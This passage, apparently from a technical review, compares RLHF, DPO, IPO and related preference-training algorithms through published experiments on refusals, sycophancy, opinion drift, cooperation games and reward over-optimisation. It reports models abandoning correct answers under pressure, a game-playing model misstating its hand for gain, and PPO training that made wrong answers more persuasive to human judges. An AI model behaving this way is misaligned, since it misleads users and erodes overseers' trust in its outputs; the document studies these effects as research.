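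Two toy examples in the literature show where the probability can go. They have the same structure but opposite outcomes. In both, a simple model places three responses on a line, and its single adjustable weight shifts probability towards one end. Each response starts at 33%. Suppose β is 1 and nearly all the comparisons involve one pair, in which the response further right is preferred and has a reward 1 higher. DPO then moves the left, middle and right responses to 9%, 24% and 67%, regardless of the reward of the response outside the pair.

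| Rewards (left, middle, right) | Pair that raters compare | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Left and middle | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Middle and right | 2.00 | 1.85 |

The first row follows an example in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). Both rated responses become less likely, and the model extrapolates correctly to a better one that no rater saw. The second row is a counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues, in which the probability of the best response drops from 33% to 9%, even with unlimited comparisons and no labelling errors. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have made that response more likely. Whether extrapolation helps depends on whether the model's internal geometry matches what people want, which a developer can't tell from the loss.

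In real language models, DPO can raise the probability of answers that are unrelated or opposite to the preferred one. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". They explain that a training step moves the model along the difference between the vectors for the two words. Whatever the words have in common largely cancels, and the remainder can point towards something unrelated or opposite. Some shifts were harmless, as when Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", mostly moved to other spellings of "yes".

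### Training to refuse that lowered refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same effect could undo safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and had each model write two responses to every unsafe prompt in their training set. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. The researchers ran DPO on these pairs without trying to preserve helpfulness, so nothing in the objective favoured compliance.

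Refusal rates on the training prompts still fell, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over a very similar one lowered the probability of both, and much of that probability moved to compliant responses.

To find the pairs responsible, the team derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$. The first term is large when the two sums are large and point the same way. When the team grouped pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by score, the order of the groups exactly matched how far the probability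 of their chosen responses fell, and in low-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the falls.

In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusals rise instead of fall. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The damage depended on both the data and the algorithm. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models did not cause it. Every condition in the experiment used DPO, so the results don't show what PPO would have done with the same labels.

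The fall in likelihood is well established, but the evidence that it reduces refusals comes mainly from these two small models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites the refusal result as a reason for changing the training procedure on pairs where the preference signal is weak. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, instead changes the loss, using prior reward scores to reweight the rejected response so that two good answers scoring 0.95 and 0.91 are not treated as a success and a failure. *Suan* (2026) attributes displacement to the gradients of direct methods in general, which would mean that replacing DPO with a similar method does not solve the problem.

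### What a fixed dataset leaves open

A fixed dataset also leaves the probabilities DPO assigns to responses outside it almost unconstrained. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and a dataset of two comparisons between the first two, each of which wins once. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever those two are equally likely, so they could have 50% each, or almost nothing each, with the third response taking the rest. An online method would soon generate the third response and score it with the reward model.

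Song and colleagues turned this into a general result about coverage. Global coverage means that no model the training might produce gives any response more than $C$ times the probability that the reference model gives it, for some constant $C$. They proved that DPO and IPO are guaranteed to approach the best model only if this condition holds. For online RLHF, it is enough that the reference model covers the models within a limited KL divergence of it. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, that limit is $2R/\beta$.

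Language models give almost every string some probability, so global coverage technically nearly always holds, but with a $C$ so large that the guarantee is useless. On the other hand, the proof only shows that a terrible model can fit the data well. Gopalan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce that model. Their own example does not settle this, because it concerns the model that minimises the loss.

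*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examined several explanations for why online training can help even though the model's own samples contain no new information about what people prefer. It found most support for one based on the difference between judging and writing. When a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce, a reward model can learn to recognise it from limited comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among models that do well by that simple standard. The advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. One drawback is that an agreeable tone is presumably also easy to recognise, so the same process could reinforce it.

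### Over-optimisation, with and without a reward model

Online RLHF pays for its extra coverage by relying on the reward model's score for every new response, including scores that are wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the cost in a synthetic set-up. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the data for a second reward model. Optimising too hard against the second model's score lowered the gold one. For reinforcement learning the gold score follows this curve:

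$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The score rises, peaks, and then falls.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third offline method at seven values of β, with GPT-4 as judge. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model, and the curve used to describe over-optimisation in RLHF also fitted these results well. With a loose KL budget, the best model had trained on only a quarter of the data. How accurately DPO's implicit reward ranked the pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the model's summaries.

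The two methods over-optimise for different reasons, so their side effects should differ. Online RLHF should learn whatever the reward model overrates, even if no rater preferred it. DPO should extrapolate whatever simple patterns separate the chosen from the rejected responses in its dataset. Length is the documented example of such a pattern. Smaller models relied on it more, as did models with a tight KL budget. Raising β to keep the model close to its starting point may therefore make this side effect worse.

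### Two ways of staying close to the reference model

RLHF and DPO both use β, but they apply it to different responses. RLHF estimates the KL divergence from responses that the model in training has just written. If the model starts to favour a strange response, that response appears in the samples and incurs a penalty. DPO applies β only to the two responses in each preference pair.

In the earlier example, training moved 0.29 of probability to unrated responses. If that probability spreads over all of them in proportion to their earlier probabilities, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.25. If it all goes to one response that used to have a probability of 0.001, the divergence is about 1.55, six times as much. DPO's loss is 0.585 in both cases, so it doesn't determine how far the model moves from the reference.

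Song and colleagues tested a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty on the model's own samples, which need no labels. On the Reddit task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 49.0 with HyPO and 69.0 with DPO. A lower divergence was expected because HyPO penalises it directly, but the win rate was also higher, at 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. The one honesty-related measure, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and it changed little. Llama 3 8B scored 43.9 before training, 45.0 after DPO and 45.6 after HyPO. In that test the team trained only the network's last four layers, which limits how far any behaviour could shift.

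### IPO's bounded signal

When raters unanimously prefer one response to another, DPO can widen the gap between the two without limit, whatever β is, because the Bradley-Terry model can fit unanimity only with an infinite difference in reward. This is a practical worry because many datasets record only one choice per pair, which looks unanimous. Ordinary RLHF has some protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with observing that fitting a separate reward model itself restrains training, and that DPO removes this restraint.

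IPO replaces the unbounded reward with a probability. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, a response's reward is its chance of beating one drawn from the reference model, which can't exceed 1. The loss on a pair becomes:

$$\Big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The table shows this effect on a pair of responses that many people have rated. Each entry is the factor by which ideal training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the more popular response over the other.

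| Share of raters who prefer it | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 361 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 2.7 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.7 |

The same β produces different strengths in DPO and IPO, so the useful comparison is within each column. DPO treats a near-unanimous preference as thousands of times stronger than a weak one, while IPO treats it as about twice as strong. IPO would therefore not remove a 62% preference for flattery, and at a given overall strength it would give that preference more weight than DPO would, relative to preferences raters agree on, such as refusing a plainly dangerous request.

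IPO also doesn't stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one moves. In the example with 0.10 and 0.01, at β = 0.1, the loss falls from 25 to about 7.3. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement with IPO. In the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, however, IPO kept models closer to the reference model at the same β and made over-optimisation milder.

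### How far the gaps close

Few of these differences are fixed features of the algorithms. A developer can run DPO online, drawing both responses from the model as it trains and having a judge pick one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train models to resist attacks, but found training more stable when the responses came from a slowly updated average of the model instead of its latest version. HyPO adds the missing KL penalty. An SFT term helps keep up the probability of the chosen response, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the decline largely disappeared with such a term, though it includes no comparison without one.

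These repairs have limits. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the same models that Razin and colleagues then trained, so collecting a model's own responses only once isn't enough. A well-trained model also tends to write two similar answers, which makes displacement worse. Online DPO should correct itself, because newly compliant answers would appear among the samples and the judge would rank them below refusals, but this works only if the judge sees enough of them. DPO with fresh samples, a judge and an explicit KL penalty has most of the parts of RLHF.

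### Predictions that experiments can test

For models trained from the same start on the same prompts and labels, and compared at the same measured KL divergence, the theory makes several predictions:

- If the pairs are clearly distinct, cover the model's likely responses and contain a lean towards agreement, RLHF and DPO should become sycophantic by similar amounts. A large and consistent difference would count against the view that the data matter more than the loss.
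- If most pairs contain two near-identical responses, offline DPO should weaken the behaviour it is meant to teach, and removing those pairs should restore it. Online training on the same prompts should suffer less.
- A flaw planted in the reward model, such as a bonus for flattery that no rater gave, should show up after PPO. It should not show up after DPO on the raters' original choices.
- Behaviour that no preference pair touches, such as contributions in a public goods game after training on ordinary chat, should vary more between runs of offline DPO than between runs with a KL penalty on the model's own samples.
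- Compared with DPO, IPO should do less to strengthen behaviour that raters favour almost unanimously, relative to behaviour they favour only slightly.

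## Experiments that change the algorithm and keep the data

Researchers can isolate the effect of the algorithm by training copies of one model on the same preference pairs with different algorithms and comparing how the copies behave. Four recent studies did this for behaviour beyond capability. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) compared PPO with DPO on measures including truthfulness and privacy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) added KTO and ORPO and looked at safety, factuality and diversity. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions models express on contested subjects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up a right answer under pressure. The algorithm made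 little difference in some of these experiments and a large difference in others, and unequal settings may explain part of the disagreement.

### PPO and DPO with the same side effects

Li and colleagues started with three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They fine-tuned each on the chosen responses from about 100,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models before and after SFT, and again after preference training.

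| Behaviour | Test | Change over the whole of training | Stage with most of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrongdoing | Asks whether 983 wrong actions are wrong | Missed wrongs fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT and preference training both contributed |
| Stereotypes | Asks whether the model agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
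| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Gives the model personal details to protect, then asks for them | Leaks rose by 12% | Preference training |
| Toxicity | Takes the most toxic of five continuations of a text | No clear change | None |

The 25% and 12% figures are averages over all four models and both algorithms. They appear to be relative changes, because the paper reports the fall in missed wrongs as a 31% improvement.

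Every measure with a clear trend moved in the same direction under PPO as under DPO, and the two ended only two points apart on wrongdoing. Replacing PPO with DPO in this recipe would therefore have kept all of its side effects. The earlier step of training the model to imitate the chosen responses raised agreement with stereotypes and lowered truthfulness more than either algorithm did.

The toxicity result shows that a model can learn different things from the same dataset depending on the training objective. The chosen responses had an average toxicity score of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18. SFT trains only on the chosen responses, so the model learns whatever toxicity they contain, and toxicity rose slightly at that stage. PPO and DPO use the difference between chosen and rejected responses, and toxicity came back down.

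The results on stereotypes and wrongdoing are hard to interpret because a model that had simply become readier to say "Yes" would seem both more prejudiced and more ethical. In both tests, the model answers "Yes" or "No". Answering "Yes" in the stereotype test means agreeing with a stereotype, while "Yes" is always correct in the ethics test because every action in it is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the stereotype result, that training on helpfulness makes a model more inclined to agree with its user. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether moral judgement had improved too.

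The study also had limited power to detect a difference between the algorithms. Li and colleagues took their settings from existing open-source code and did not tune each algorithm. For the two largest models they used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 2×10⁻⁸ at every stage. Janiak and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for DPO on a model of the same size. Such small steps may have kept the PPO and DPO copies close to their shared starting point, and so to each other. The error bars come from five runs, but Li and colleagues do not say whether these were separate trainings or repeated tests of one trained model.

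### Refusing unfamiliar harmful requests

The choice of algorithm made a large difference to refusals. Janiak and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B after SFT on ordinary instructions, with no safety examples. They trained copies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples. They then tested the models on harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the safety training data, and from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, which were new to the models.

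Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each model's answers were harmful, and human annotators agreed with 98.4% of the decisions they checked. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered at the higher of two sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The last column gives results for the DataAdvisor test with a different base model, Qwen2, which the team did not train with PPO.

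| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | DataAdvisor, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 83.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | – |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 15.8% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 59.8% |

The SFT model in the first row never trained on the safety data, so comparing it with the others is not fair. The other four rows share their data and starting model. Their rates differ by at most seven points on familiar requests, but on DataAdvisor the LLaMA models range from 2% to almost 46%. A developer who tested only on requests like those in the training set would have missed most of the difference. By the judge's count, none of the four LLaMA models refused more than about 5% of harmless prompts, so PPO and DPO did not achieve their low rates by refusing everything.

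ORPO came last on all three collections with both base models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in its loss may be responsible. The order of the other methods depends on the base model. DPO let through far fewer of the DataAdvisor requests than KTO with LLaMA, and far more with Qwen2. Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two base models, but their safety figures for DPO and KTO do not support that.

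The team also tested best-of-16 selection, using the reward model used to train the PPO copy. The selected responses still answered 73.9% of the DataAdvisor requests. The SFT model rarely refused these requests, so its 16 samples often contained no refusal to select. PPO applied the reward model repeatedly while updating the model, so refusals could become more common at each step. The same reward model can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on how a developer applies it.

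The algorithms were not compared on equal terms. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty after seeing false refusals rise in their evaluation set, but report no similar tuning for the others. ORPO's learning rate was eight times that of DPO and KTO. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they do not measure variation between training runs. A gap of 40 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but better settings might have narrowed it.

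### Factuality and diversity

The rankings on factuality are much less secure. For general instructions, the same judge decided whether each answer was at least as factual as a reference answer. On AlpacaEval, a set of unfamiliar prompts, KTO met that standard 66.9% of the time, DPO 66.2%, ORPO 62.1% and PPO 58.9%, compared with 60.5% for the SFT model. Janiak and colleagues conclude from results like these that DPO and KTO are the strongest on factuality.

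The paper is inconsistent about PPO's score on AlpacaEval at low temperature. One table reports 58.9%, but the error rate in another implies 65.7%, which would put PPO level with KTO. The tables agree on the scores for DPO and KTO, so only PPO's score is in doubt.

The definition of factuality includes completeness, which may also have helped DPO and KTO, since the paper rates them the least concise of the four at the higher temperature. Human annotators agreed with the judge on factuality only 77.6% of the time.

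The one test that did not depend on a general-purpose judge used a classifier to check summaries of Reddit posts for claims the posts did not support. The four algorithms scored between 80.5% and 81.2%, so the choice of algorithm made almost no difference on this test.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared SFT with PPO-based RLHF. Models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar prompts, but their outputs were less varied. This loss of variety is a side effect, since no training objective rewards sameness.

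Janiak and colleagues extended the comparison to newer algorithms. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and averaged three measures of how much the responses differed. On familiar prompts, the average ranged from 0.459 for KTO to 0.485 for ORPO, compared with 0.469 for the SFT model. However, one of the three measures, based on similarity of meaning, showed a loss of diversity with every algorithm except ORPO.

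Li and colleagues measured a related property, the perplexity of text that each model wrote itself. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for its next token, so a lower value means more predictable text. For Llama-7B it fell from 6.38 before post-training to 6.10 after SFT, then to 5.72 with PPO or 5.94 with DPO. Both algorithms made the models more predictable than SFT had, but neither consistently had the larger effect. PPO gave the lower value for Llama-7B and the largest Pythia model, while DPO did so for the two smaller Pythia models.

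### Opinions on contested subjects

In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm's effect on a behaviour depended on whether the preference pairs contained anything to learn about that behaviour. The team used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and a manual check of 100 answers agreed with it 92% of the time. They measured change as the shift in the average probability of a stance, so 0.10 means ten percentage points.

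SFT set most of the models' opinions. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised that share by only 1 point and made supportive responses more common. The datasets lean the same way, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

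The team then trained the models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report little or no change, which is slightly overstated. With UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, but by only 0.01 under DPO. Still, most shifts were smaller than those from SFT. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the datasets, whose chosen and rejected responses differ mostly in style and length and take nearly the same stance.

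To give the algorithms a clear signal, the researchers had another model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always labelled the supporting response as chosen, and the other reversed the labels. The table shows how far each algorithm moved a model towards the favoured stance on immigration.

| SFT data | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
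|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca | Support | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.02 |

The paper's main conclusion rests on the WildChat rows, which come from Llama 3 3B. In those rows, DPO changed the model's opinions a great deal, SimPO changed them modestly, and PPO hardly changed them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty and found that the model drifted further when the penalty was smaller.

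But PPO did not always preserve the opinions that SFT instilled. When the starting model had trained on Alpaca and the data favoured opposition, PPO shifted it towards opposition by an average of 0.36 across all 11 subjects, compared with 0.27 for DPO and 0.02 for SimPO. The appendix prints identical shifts for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B after Alpaca training, presumably through a copying error, so it is unclear which model produced them.

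The difference between the two starting points may come from how PPO explores. PPO can reward only responses the model generates, and the WildChat-trained model rarely took sides. Its share of neutral responses on abortion must have been at least 0.86, because DPO later lowered it by that much. Alpaca-trained models take sides more readily, so PPO has more opinionated responses to reward. DPO trains directly on the opinionated responses in the preference data, whether or not the model would have written them.

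Learning rates may also explain some of the gap. Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO at 1×10⁻⁵, and PPO and SimPO at 5×10⁻⁷, 20 times lower. They argue that SimPO changes the model less because its loss gives little further push once the chosen response leads by a set margin, and they support this by showing that changing the margin made little difference. They also varied PPO's KL penalty and DPO's β, but not the learning rate. The results therefore show that three common configurations behave differently, but they are weaker evidence that the losses cause the difference.

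### A puzzle about β in DPO

In one of those experiments, Bhatia and colleagues report that DPO changed the model's opinions less when β was smaller. This contradicts the usual account of DPO, in which a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model.

The reason may be that β affects how fast a model learns as well as where it would end up. With $g$ again standing for the change in a response's log probability, the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is:

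$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\;\sigma\big(-\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))\big)\;\nabla_\theta\big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training both values of $g$ are zero, so $\sigma$ is one half and the multiplier in front of the last term is $\beta/2$. This is 0.05 when β is 0.1 and 0.005 when β is 0.01. A smaller β therefore makes the model's early steps shorter, although it also sets a more distant target. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the model with the smaller β may have changed less, even though it would eventually have changed more.

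This explanation holds fully only for plain gradient descent. Bhatia and colleagues report using Adam for SFT and PPO, and Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor such as β. If they also used Adam for DPO, something else must explain part of the result. For example, a model with a small β may have moved far from the reference model in ways that counting supporting and opposing answers does not detect. In any case, a published β is a poor guide to how much DPO has changed a model unless the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimiser are also known.

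### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

Blank and colleagues found that every preference algorithm they tried on the same data produced the same side effect. They asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a flat statement that the answer was wrong. They measured how often a model switched to a wrong answer.

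For OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning. Nothing in the preference data seems to teach this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' reasoning implies that this preference against false agreement should have made the model less sycophantic.

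The researchers traced most of the rise to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the dataset, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the test, the larger model gave way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, making the smaller model's responses the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the starting rate.

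The DPO loss helps to explain this. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the best way to predict the labels is to recognise which model wrote each response. The reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing a given response and the second's. A model trained on that reward learns to resemble the first model and differ from the second, and it may pick up habits that never appear in the training examples.

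To test this idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with DPO, using responses written by different pairs of models from the same family. The log ratio of the two author models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger author models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate the effect of their sycophancy from that of a general difference in size and ability.

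The team then kept the data fixed and replaced DPO with six other objectives: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two forms of anchored preference optimisation (APO), a relative of DPO. All six raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. (For IPO, the paper cites a different algorithm with the same initials, so it may not have tested the identity preference optimisation described earlier.) SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. The larger increase came from contrasting good responses with bad ones, whichever contrastive loss the developer picked. ORPO had been the weakest at spreading refusals to new requests in the experiments of Janiak and colleagues, but here it spread sycophancy as effectively as the other methods.

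Changing the source of the responses was much more informative than changing the loss. On Tülu 3 8B, the official preference data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the algorithm but had the two Qwen models rewrite the responses, sycophancy rose to more than double its level after SFT. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in some comparisons and not in others.

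Deleting 60,000 suspicious examples did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge choose from a large pool.

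These results cover one type of sycophancy in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the comparison leaves out PPO. A reward model trained on the same pairs would probably learn to tell the authors apart too, and PPO could then train in the same behaviour. But PPO would apply that reward to the model's own responses, including any that the reward model scored badly, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

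None of the four studies compares GRPO with the other algorithms, and none measures deception. In their GRPO experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward, not the algorithm. Compared with a neutral run, the average sycophancy score ended higher in 19 of the 20 runs that promoted a value and lower in all 20 that suppressed one, though most of the individual differences were small.

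## Experiments that change the reward or the feedback

If the reward matters more than the algorithm, changing only the reward should change behaviour a great deal, perhaps even in situations that the training never covered. A full test would train a model with each combination of two rewards and two algorithms and compare the four results. Most researchers vary only the reward or only the algorithm. Varying only the reward can show that it matters, but not that it matters more than the algorithm.

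### Moral and selfish rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used a version in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate.

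The team trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with PPO against a tit-for-tat opponent that copied the model's last move. They kept the algorithm the same and changed the reward.

| Reward for each move | What the model learned in training |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | To follow this rule nearly always |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
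| Its own points, with the same −3 penalty | To mix cooperation and defection without breaking the rule |

Changing the reward alone was enough to turn a defecting model into a cooperating one. The model trained on the selfish reward did not learn to score well even for itself. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player earns 30 points by always cooperating but only 13 by always defecting. The model probably learned to defect because the reward for each move counted only the points from that move.

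A moral reward could also partly undo selfish training. When the team switched from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training, the model became more cooperative. By the end, it still cooperated less than models that had moral rewards throughout, but it played much like them in later tests.

Those tests used four other games and new labels for the moves. The model that had learned the rule against betraying cooperators followed it in all four. The model rewarded for the players' combined points cooperated almost every time, even in a game where defecting produces the higher total, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise combined points. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels from training, the models' behaviour changed, so part of what they had learned was tied to particular words.

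In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it a narcissism questionnaire and the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much to share with another who has no say. Its answers and choices were consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training. Because the comparison is with the same model before this training, it does not separate the effect of the selfish reward from other effects of reinforcement learning. A second model trained in the same way to cooperate would be a useful control.

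### When both players are learning

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, came closest to the full grid. They trained several open models to play against themselves in the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods. In one of the division games, each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. Their combined payoff is highest if they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more.

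When each player's reward was its own points, GRPO led to greedy play in every game and every model family. This reward included points from later rounds, unlike the one in Tennant and colleagues' experiment, so short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation. The problem is that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, even though that player is also learning.

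The team tried two remedies. One kept GRPO and rewarded each player for the sum of both players' points. The other kept the selfish reward but replaced GRPO with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that gives each move this weight in training:

$$W_t=A_t+c\,\gamma\,B_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k$$

$A_t$ is the move's advantage, or how much better it turned out for the learning player than moves in comparable games. $B_t$ is the same quantity for the opponent. The discount $\gamma$ gives less weight to distant rounds, and $c$ sets the strength of the second term. (The paper writes $c$ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) In the prisoner's dilemma, $c$ was 0.5 and $\gamma$ was 0.9, so $c\gamma$ was 0.45.

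Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the player and +3 for the opponent. If the player's earlier moves went well, with a discounted sum of +1, the weight is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1 = 0.35, and training makes the generous move more likely. If they went badly, with a sum of −1, the weight is −2.35, and training makes it less likely. The player therefore learns to be generous only when its earlier moves have gone well.

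| Reward | GRPO | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Greedy play | Cooperates with cooperators and resists defectors |
| Both players' points | Cooperates, but defectors exploit it | Not tested |

Advantage Alignment produced agents that played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the division game without messages, the agents received about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. When the game included messages, they learned to maximise the joint payoff in six of eight training runs.

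So a new algorithm removed the greed without changing the reward, and did so more robustly than the new reward did. This counts against the simplest version of the view that only the reward matters. But Advantage Alignment uses the opponent's payoffs in each update, which the selfish reward leaves out, whereas replacing PPO with DPO adds no such information. The experiments also tested the models only in the games they had trained on, though against various opponents, so they can't show whether greed or cooperation spreads to other behaviour.

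The selfish reward also affected honesty, depending on the opponent. Models that played against themselves told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, probably because lying gains nothing against an opponent that claims everything anyway. In a single training run, Piche and colleagues instead trained a model against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that was not learning, and the trained model sometimes misstated its hand to get more coins.

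### Rewarding arguments that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and 10 minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

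| Task and reward | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on human judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

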